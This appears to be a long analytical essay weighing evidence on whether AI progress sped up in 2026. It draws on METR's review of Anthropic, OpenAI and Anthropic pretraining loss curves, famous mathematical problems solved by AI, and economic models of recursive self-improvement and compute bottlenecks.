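The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. Progress across the industry sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nostalgebraist attributes this to OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and took the lead, while Anthropic's kept improving at the same rate. In this account, Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, and the change is visible even in the public ECI.

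Each company has sped up only once, so the leading edge is not moving about four times as fast as it did before reasoning models. We would expect that speed if AI's help had added a new acceleration on top of the one in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether the second break needs a new explanation, since Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

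Two pieces of evidence favour this reading. The highest ECI score across all developers rose by about 15 points a year both before and after the summer of 2025. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. So METR and nostalgebraist may not disagree much about how the acceleration began.

They differ about what has kept the pace up since. METR saw Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI's help accounts for most of the current acceleration, although outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. It already had the method by then, so the delay would have to be in how heavily Anthropic used it.

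The two explanations lead to different forecasts. OpenAI's switch to reasoning models produced a steeper line that then stayed roughly straight, and a late switch at Anthropic should do the same. Help from AI ought to grow as the models improve, so it could keep steepening the line, unless research gets harder just as quickly. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is too small to show which explanation is right, given an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A more direct test would be how much computing power Anthropic used on reinforcement learning for each model since 2024. A large increase in mid-2025 would make nostalgebraist's case much stronger.

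### Computing power for training and for experiments

METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. According to Lorica, METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

METR could check this because it saw Anthropic's training compute directly. The test is whether that compute grew *faster* than before, since the earlier trend already includes the effect of steady growth in compute from one generation of models to the next.

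Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As a rough estimate, suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year, better algorithms add a factor of 3, and capability scores rise by a fixed amount with every doubling of effective compute. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. For scores to rise twice as fast, it would have to grow 225-fold a year. If algorithms still contributed only a factor of 3, training compute would have to grow 75-fold. A company might do that once, for an unusually large model, but it could not keep it up while the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year.

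Training runs are not the only use of computing power in research, however. Researchers also need it to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR did not rule out growth in this experiment compute. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, including AI's contribution, and C is experiment compute:

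software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive but they have no extra computing power, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. A sensible company with four times as many ideas ready to test would buy more computing power for experiments or take some from other uses. If it quadruples that computing power too, progress speeds up fourfold.

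On a logarithmic scale, labour then supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), summarising Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%, which gives AI 44% and experiment compute 36% and leaves 20% unexplained. Interviews in METR's assessment fit the idea. One researcher reported being limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code.

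Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same, and acknowledges that this is the weak point. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and paying customers. If costs rise steeply, the company would expand its experiments less, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power.

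METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may also measure different things. Someone who asks how fast Anthropic would be moving if its researchers had no AI should count the extra experiments as an effect of AI, because without AI the company would have had less reason to run them. Someone forecasting the next acceleration should separate the effect of AI from that of the extra experiments, because AI models can improve without new chips but the number of experiments can't keep growing indefinitely without them. Monthly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute since 2024 would show whether the growth that Tadepalli infers happened.

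### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The size of the speed-up matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety commitments that includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

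METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the odds that the true ratio is above 2 close to even. The choice of baseline could determine which side of 2 the ratio falls on. METR compared recent progress with an average over nineteen months. The fastest sustained stretch may have been quicker than that average, and using it as the baseline would lower the ratio. But AI was already giving some help by 2025, so a baseline from before that help could be slower, which would raise the ratio.

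In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were getting too easy to register further gains. This is compatible with METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Progress with AI would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as without it.

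METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The policy applies even if Anthropic only expects a doubling, so there is a good argument for acting before the statistics are conclusive.

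### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models. Its chief scientist published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to support a proposal for shared safety limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers calculate it. They give the model the start of a text and note the probability it assigns to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. They repeat this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. The average is also called log-perplexity.

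The table gives values from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column undoes the logarithm to give the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
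| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same hidden sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about 4 and 10.

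A company at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in five or six months if the new rate continues, but would take about three years at the old rate.

The ratio of seven is fragile because loss didn't fall slowly and steadily across the earlier points. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which took about a year if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022 but only four months if it dates from ChatGPT's release that November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

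The slope of 0.022 therefore averages a steep drop and a long plateau. OpenAI's progress in 2026 was at most about twice as fast as during the steep drop, and may have been slower. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by 0.04 to 0.05 a year on average, so the recent rate is three to four times the long-run average. Something clearly changed in early 2026, but the plateau before that was as unusual as the fall in loss afterward.

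Part of the plateau could come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that puts 5% more text into each token makes each token about 5% harder to predict. At a loss of 0.9, that adds about 0.045, enough to hide two years of improvement at the old rate. The tokenizer change could not explain why loss started to fall quickly in 2026, two years later.

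Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, worries that the curve's shape comes from testing on code, because companies have put more code into recent training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested a similar concern on 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material moved closely together, and the choice of test material made little difference to the main result. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the sample didn't include OpenAI's models and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

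### Delayed work and unused computing power

If the break is real, OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. The kink in METR's chart coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also kept adding chips during those two years. Once pretraining worked again, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and train several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while the largest training runs usually take three or four, so the runs may have overlapped.

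gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It accounts for the plateau as well as the fall, which a story about AI's help does not. GPT-4.5 gives it further support. OpenAI released that unusually large model in early 2025, and by Mowshowitz's reading it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore already reach that level by paying for a bigger model, and the first part of the 2026 fall only recovered ground. OpenAI's researchers also credited its coding agent with a part in the key insights only for GPT-6.2 Astra, near the end of the series.

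Pachocki seems to think AI's largest contribution is still to come. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects AI to contribute to them.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis, which would be a good test of gw's account. If the 2026 models lie on the older models' curve, OpenAI only used more compute. If their loss is lower than the curve predicts, OpenAI found better methods, and the next question is when it found them. Methods from 2024 and 2025 would support the idea of a backlog, while a cluster from mid-2026 would make it more plausible that AI helped find them.

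A backlog eventually runs out, so even without those data, two or three more models should be enough to tell whether the faster fall in loss is continuing. If loss returns to its long-run average rate of decline, it will drop by about 0.05 over the next year, compared with 0.16 if the new slope continues.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR added a comparison to its earlier post. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to the preceding period, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss values can't be compared directly.

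This comparison gives some support to gw's view. Anthropic, which kept improving its pretraining, had the milder break, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's break came from catching up. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster without a two-year backlog, something else must have contributed, such as larger training runs, better methods or help from AI. It isn't possible to tell which from the curve alone.

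The change in loss is also a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation that reasoning training arrived late at Anthropic. Kaplan stresses that pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Late reasoning training could raise Anthropic's capability scores, and so could at most explain the AECI break. The faster fall in loss would need a second cause. METR calls the change in loss less clear, so this objection is modest for now.

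### Why capability scores show no matching break

OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in early 2026, but METR finds no break at that time in the best models' capability scores on either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues set out in November. METR thought a similar break in the scores would have been reasonable to expect, since a model that predicts text better is usually more capable in other ways too.

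Pretraining loss doesn't reflect much of what later training adds. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a great deal but hardly changed loss.

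In Ivanov's study of open models, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall. By this estimate, about half of the progress in capability would have happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis for why the measures might disagree, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as a reasoning model's intermediate steps. A model that gains more from thinking for longer can score higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have improved through both pretraining and better use of output tokens, in proportions that have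 changed over time. The ECI and MCI reflect the combined result because both let models use output tokens flexibly.

In a hypothetical example, a company's capability score rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 14 of these points come from better use of output tokens and 1 comes from lower loss. In 2026, 5 come from better use of output tokens and 10 from lower loss. The loss curve then departs sharply from its earlier trend, although overall progress has not changed.

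The hypothesis holds only if the two contributions offset each other fairly closely, which would be a coincidence unless something connects them. A limited budget could connect them, because a company that moves researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining should make faster progress in pretraining and slower progress in reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did this, its loss curve mainly reflects a change of priorities.

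The capability indices could also have missed a moderate acceleration. If the ECI's slope had risen from 15 to 20 points a year in February, the best score in November would be less than 4 points above the old trend line. Chance variation and the timing of releases could hide most of that difference. A sevenfold rise in the slope would have been obvious within weeks.

Anyone with access to the models could easily test METR's hypothesis by running every OpenAI model since GPT-4 on the same benchmarks with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under this limit should stay nearly flat until the end of 2025 and then turn sharply upward with the loss curve, while scores without the limit continue their steady trend. If the limited scores don't turn upward either, the models' extra skill at predicting OpenAI's code has not yet carried over to the tasks that benchmarks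 measure.

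## Famous mathematical problems solved in 2026

Evaluators choose which benchmarks to run, and lines of code can pile up without adding much to research. Open problems in mathematics avoid both weaknesses because mathematicians stated most of the famous ones decades before language models existed, and a computer can check a solution step by step. The number solved has also risen far more abruptly than any capability score. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and reports that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026.

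The previous record for a full year was four famous problems solved. Fewer than 32 were solved between 1992 and 2025, an average of less than one a year. The recent pace, equivalent to 64 a year, is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the old average.

### Three results and how people checked them

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the argument by reading it. One of them, Will Sawin,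 then showed that some arrangements have more than n^1.014 such pairs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one straight line, which would mean that the prime numbers never stray far from a predictable average. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and is too long for people to check by reading.

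Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers dealt with this in a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

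Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, the minus signs allow a shortcut for computing the determinant, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps to compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid, where c is a constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n.

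Both proofs come with Lean code, 73,000 lines from Anthropic and 440,000 from OpenAI. They were released 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) ("After the Riemann hypothesis, the algebraic P≠NP is proved"). Because two companies solved the same old problem, a lucky find by one model is an unlikely explanation. The timing is less informative, because either company may have had its proof ready and waited to release it.

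### Whether chance could produce 32

A Poisson model gives the probability of seeing k events when they happen independently and λ is the average number expected:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If problems had continued to be solved at the old record rate of four a year, the expected number in six months (λ) would be 2, and the probability of 32 or more would be about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷. Even if half of the 32 solutions turned out to be flawed or incomplete, the probability of 16 or more would be only about one in two billion.

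The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a new model or technique can solve several problems at once. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes one result whose techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. Companies also publish in batches. If the old rate of four solutions a year had come as batches of eight, one every two years on average, 32 solutions in six months would take only four batches, and the probability rises to about 1 in 7,500. If solutions came in batches of 32, one every eight years on average, it rises to 6%.

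No year between 1992 and 2025 had more than four solutions, so the old process can't plausibly account for the 32 in 2026. But the solutions came in batches, and if one improvement in AI produced most of them, a forecaster has seen only one event, which is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved had been settled by counterexamples. A counterexample can refute a general claim with a single case, and a computer might find one by searching widely. It was therefore reasonable in August to suspect that AI could do only this, in which case its successes would end when the false conjectures ran out. But Gowers also observed that models could prove difficult theorems.

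The pattern had disappeared by December. djbinder looked at the top 300 problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, and the rest were proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples also made up about a fifth (78 of 372) of a collection that OpenAI released on 6 October.

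The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to support a conclusion, partly because the categories are hard to define. Gowers gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov showed that beyond some number N the claim has no exceptions, which refutes the statement that there are exceptions beyond every N. Nobody would call that a counterexample, but a simple rule for sorting results might classify it as one.

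### Effort, fame and value

OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to its model to get those 372 results, a yield of about 9%. Only 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was between $1,000 and $11,000, which is little compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

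Nobody had made such a sweep with earlier models, so the count reflects both better AI and the decision to try it on famous problems. If the models of early 2026 could already have solved ten of the 32, ability rose more gradually than the count. Researchers could check by giving those models the same problems and budget now. The models couldn't simply recall the answers, because their training data predate the solutions.

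The surge in solutions to famous problems also appears under a different ranking, so it is not an artifact of counting mentions. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release had apparent solutions, some perhaps partial, to 90 of those 500.

Neither ranking measures difficulty. Papers may mention a problem often because it is easy to state, or because other theorems depend on it, as many do on the Riemann hypothesis. For VP ≠ VNP, some evidence of difficulty comes from an expert. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"; 张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a better approach for future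 counts, a set of open problems that mathematicians sorted into tiers of significance in advance.

The value of the results is even harder to judge from a count. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a proof of 17 million lines is worth little until somebody extracts its ideas, and human understanding has probably grown much less than 70-fold.

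### A surge without faster AI progress

The number of famous problems solved could also have jumped while AI improved at a steady pace. Mathematicians tend to solve easier problems before those problems become famous, so the ones that stay unsolved for decades are probably slightly too hard for the best mathematicians. An AI system that passes that level would become able to solve many of them at about the same time.

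In an invented example, the difficulties of 100 famous problems follow a bell curve centred on 170 ECI points, with a standard deviation of 5. A model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its score. The best model starts at 153 and gains 7.5 points every half-year, which is the ECI's actual pace since the first reasoning models. It solves 3 new problems in the first half-year, then 32, 52 and 13. The jump from 3 to 32 comes entirely from how the difficulties are distributed, since the model's score rises at a constant rate.

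During the rush of late November, Aaronson wrote that the week resembled what he had always imagined "the beginning of an AI singularity to look and feel like" (quoted in Herbst, *167 Years, Then a Week*, 2026). In the example, the same rush occurs without any acceleration in AI. The surge would be gentler if the problems varied more in difficulty, so the argument depends on the famous problems being similar in difficulty, which is plausible but unproven.

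### One-time harvest or lasting rate

In a one-time harvest, AI solves every problem within its reach and then the old rate resumes, which produces a level jump in the total number of problems solved. A lasting rise in the rate is a trend break. The table follows a hypothetical list of 100 open problems, 32 of which are solved in the first half-year.

| Problems solved in each half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
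|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, then the old record rate | 32 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each remaining problem keeps a 32% chance | 32 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| The count holds steady until the list runs out | 32 | 32 | 32 | 4 |

The second row looks like a slowdown only because the list is shrinking. The remaining problems are probably harder, so AI would have to keep improving just to hold the chance of solving each one at 32%. In the third row, that chance rises to 47% and then 89% before the list runs out. Forecasters should therefore track the share of remaining problems solved as well as the number.

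Six more months of data would distinguish the first row from the others. At the old record rate, the probability of ten or more solutions in half a year would be about 1 in 20,000. But if companies take a year or two to try everything their present models can solve, the solutions would arrive gradually and could be mistaken for evidence of the second row.

The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve in October offer a sharper test. Researchers could give each new model the same problems and the same three hours, and rerun the October model for comparison, since a second attempt will solve a few by luck. If later models keep solving many more than the October model does, the range of problems AI can solve is still growing. If they don't, the autumn's results came mostly from trying AI on problems that were already within its reach.

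New questions can't run out in the same way. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model answered six or seven of ten research-level questions in the June round of a test called First Proof. Later rounds of similar difficulty would show whether performance is still rising. There are also many older problems beyond the famous lists, and the website Left to Solve has 57,410 open problems. Solutions to the top 100 problems could therefore stop coming while the total number of solutions continued to grow.

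Two problems give some evidence against a simple harvest. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October release, lists a lower bound on the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent. That bound grows only as the cube of the grid's size. Seven weeks later, the VP ≠ VNP proofs raised it above every fixed power. Also in October, OpenAI's model ruled out zeros of Riemann's function in the outer quarter of the strip where they might lie, and in November Alpöge and Claude dealt with the rest. AI had thus solved by November two problems that it had only partly solved in October. Better models could explain this, but so could a larger budget for two prize problems. OpenAI had already gone beyond its standard procedure to get the October result on Riemann's function.

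## When faster progress would feed itself: recursive improvement and explosive growth

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily lead to further acceleration. A company that doubles its research budget improves its models faster, but its pace rises only once. Recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, could raise the pace repeatedly. Better AI adds research labour, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find, so whether the pace keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger.

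In the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), making research more productive from the start speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvements amplify one another or their benefits die away. Progress can therefore be rapid even when the benefit of each improvement dies away. Improvements can also start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible. For both reasons, the twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic isn't enough to determine whether AI progress is feeding itself.

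### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Most analyses adapt a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. With A for the quality of AI software, L for research labour and c for a constant, it is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A can stand for software efficiency, which doubles when software needs half as much computing power to do the same thing. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the percentage rate once its efficiency has doubled.

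With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up only if λ is greater than β, and it is then hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows down. Researchers often write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research.

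*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two invented ones that start at the same speed.

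| | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 3.4 months | 12 days | 1.5 years |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 1 | 5.9 months | 4.5 years | 18 years |

In the first case, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula gives infinite quality after 19 months. In the third case, software still becomes a thousand times better, but it takes most of two decades.

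A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes λ to be at most 1. The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how soon it does so also depends on λ. If λ is 0.7 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17.

Ord also points out that growth can't reach infinity by a finite date unless the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the first row of the table, software eventually doubles every 12 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Improvements would have to reach the AIs doing the research faster than that, for example by running existing models more efficiently or giving them a little extra training. If those methods stop producing gains, progress could still be very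 fast, but growth would no longer be hyperbolic.

The formula also assumes that AI can do every research task. Any tasks that still need people hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that acceleration then depends on how quickly the share of such tasks shrinks, because when that share halves, people can spend twice as long on each remaining task. If no task can stand in for another, and λ and β are 1.40 and 1.01, then for progress to accelerate, every doubling of software quality has to remove at least 39% of the tasks that still need people.

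Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the actual speed. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The remaining share therefore shrank by about a quarter in five months, which is roughly how long software efficiency took to double at the earlier pace. That decline is fast, but smaller than 39%.

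### Experiment compute as a second input

With E for experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, and γ for its weight relative to labour, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × (L^(1−γ) × E^γ)^λ × A^(−β)

When experiment compute (E) is fixed and AI supplies the labour, growth accelerates only if (1−γ)λ is greater than β. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, this requires γ, the weight on experiment compute, to be below 28%. Greenblatt's weight of 45%, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, exceeds that limit. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a weight of about two-thirds, which would cut the returns to labour roughly threefold, to below 1.

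This version still lets a company make up for missing compute with enough extra labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, compute stops mattering in the long run and the condition is again that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort however much labour is added. Growth must eventually slow unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, a possibility Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

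The maximum speed-up could be large. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

Even with a ceiling, there could be a large burst of progress. Suppose σ is 0.83, λ and β are both 1, and labour and compute start with equal weight. If AI suddenly supplies 1,000 times as much labour, software progress becomes about ten times as fast. But faster progress also means that new ideas become harder to find sooner, and after four doublings the pace is back where it started. Those doublings take about seven months instead of 18. Progress then slows further unless the company adds chips, so the burst raises the level of software without causing a lasting acceleration.

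Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and about zero when they counted experiments close in size to the leading models. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the models grew. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

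The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Other evidence also conflicts. Josephson describes work at the University of Chicago suggesting that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might get better at this.

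### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known evidence on β comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

These findings are compatible with self-sustaining acceleration. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace doubled about four times. If λ is 1, this puts β at about 0.2. If chips had supplied research labour in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated enormously. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which is far too high for acceleration. Their measure of research effort includes equipment as well as labour,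 so the return to labour alone would be lower in both cases.

Estimates for AI software fall between these extremes. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour.

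Another problem is that labour and computing power grew together. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, algorithms improve three- to fourfold in a year with 4 times as much hardware and the equivalent of 1.6 times as much labour. The return to labour is about 2.7 if labour accounts for all of that improvement, but about 0.9 if hardware accounts for two-thirds of it. We can't tell from historical totals which is right, so companies would have to vary the two inputs separately.

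The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. In July, METR (2026) used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out how much human effort the records took. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and this hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That implies a β near zero for this problem.

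METR doubts that such a low β would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, a 1% gain had cost only about $200, so if those records are included, ideas appear to have become much harder to find. METR analyses the early records separately because contributors had mostly imported techniques that others had already paid to develop.

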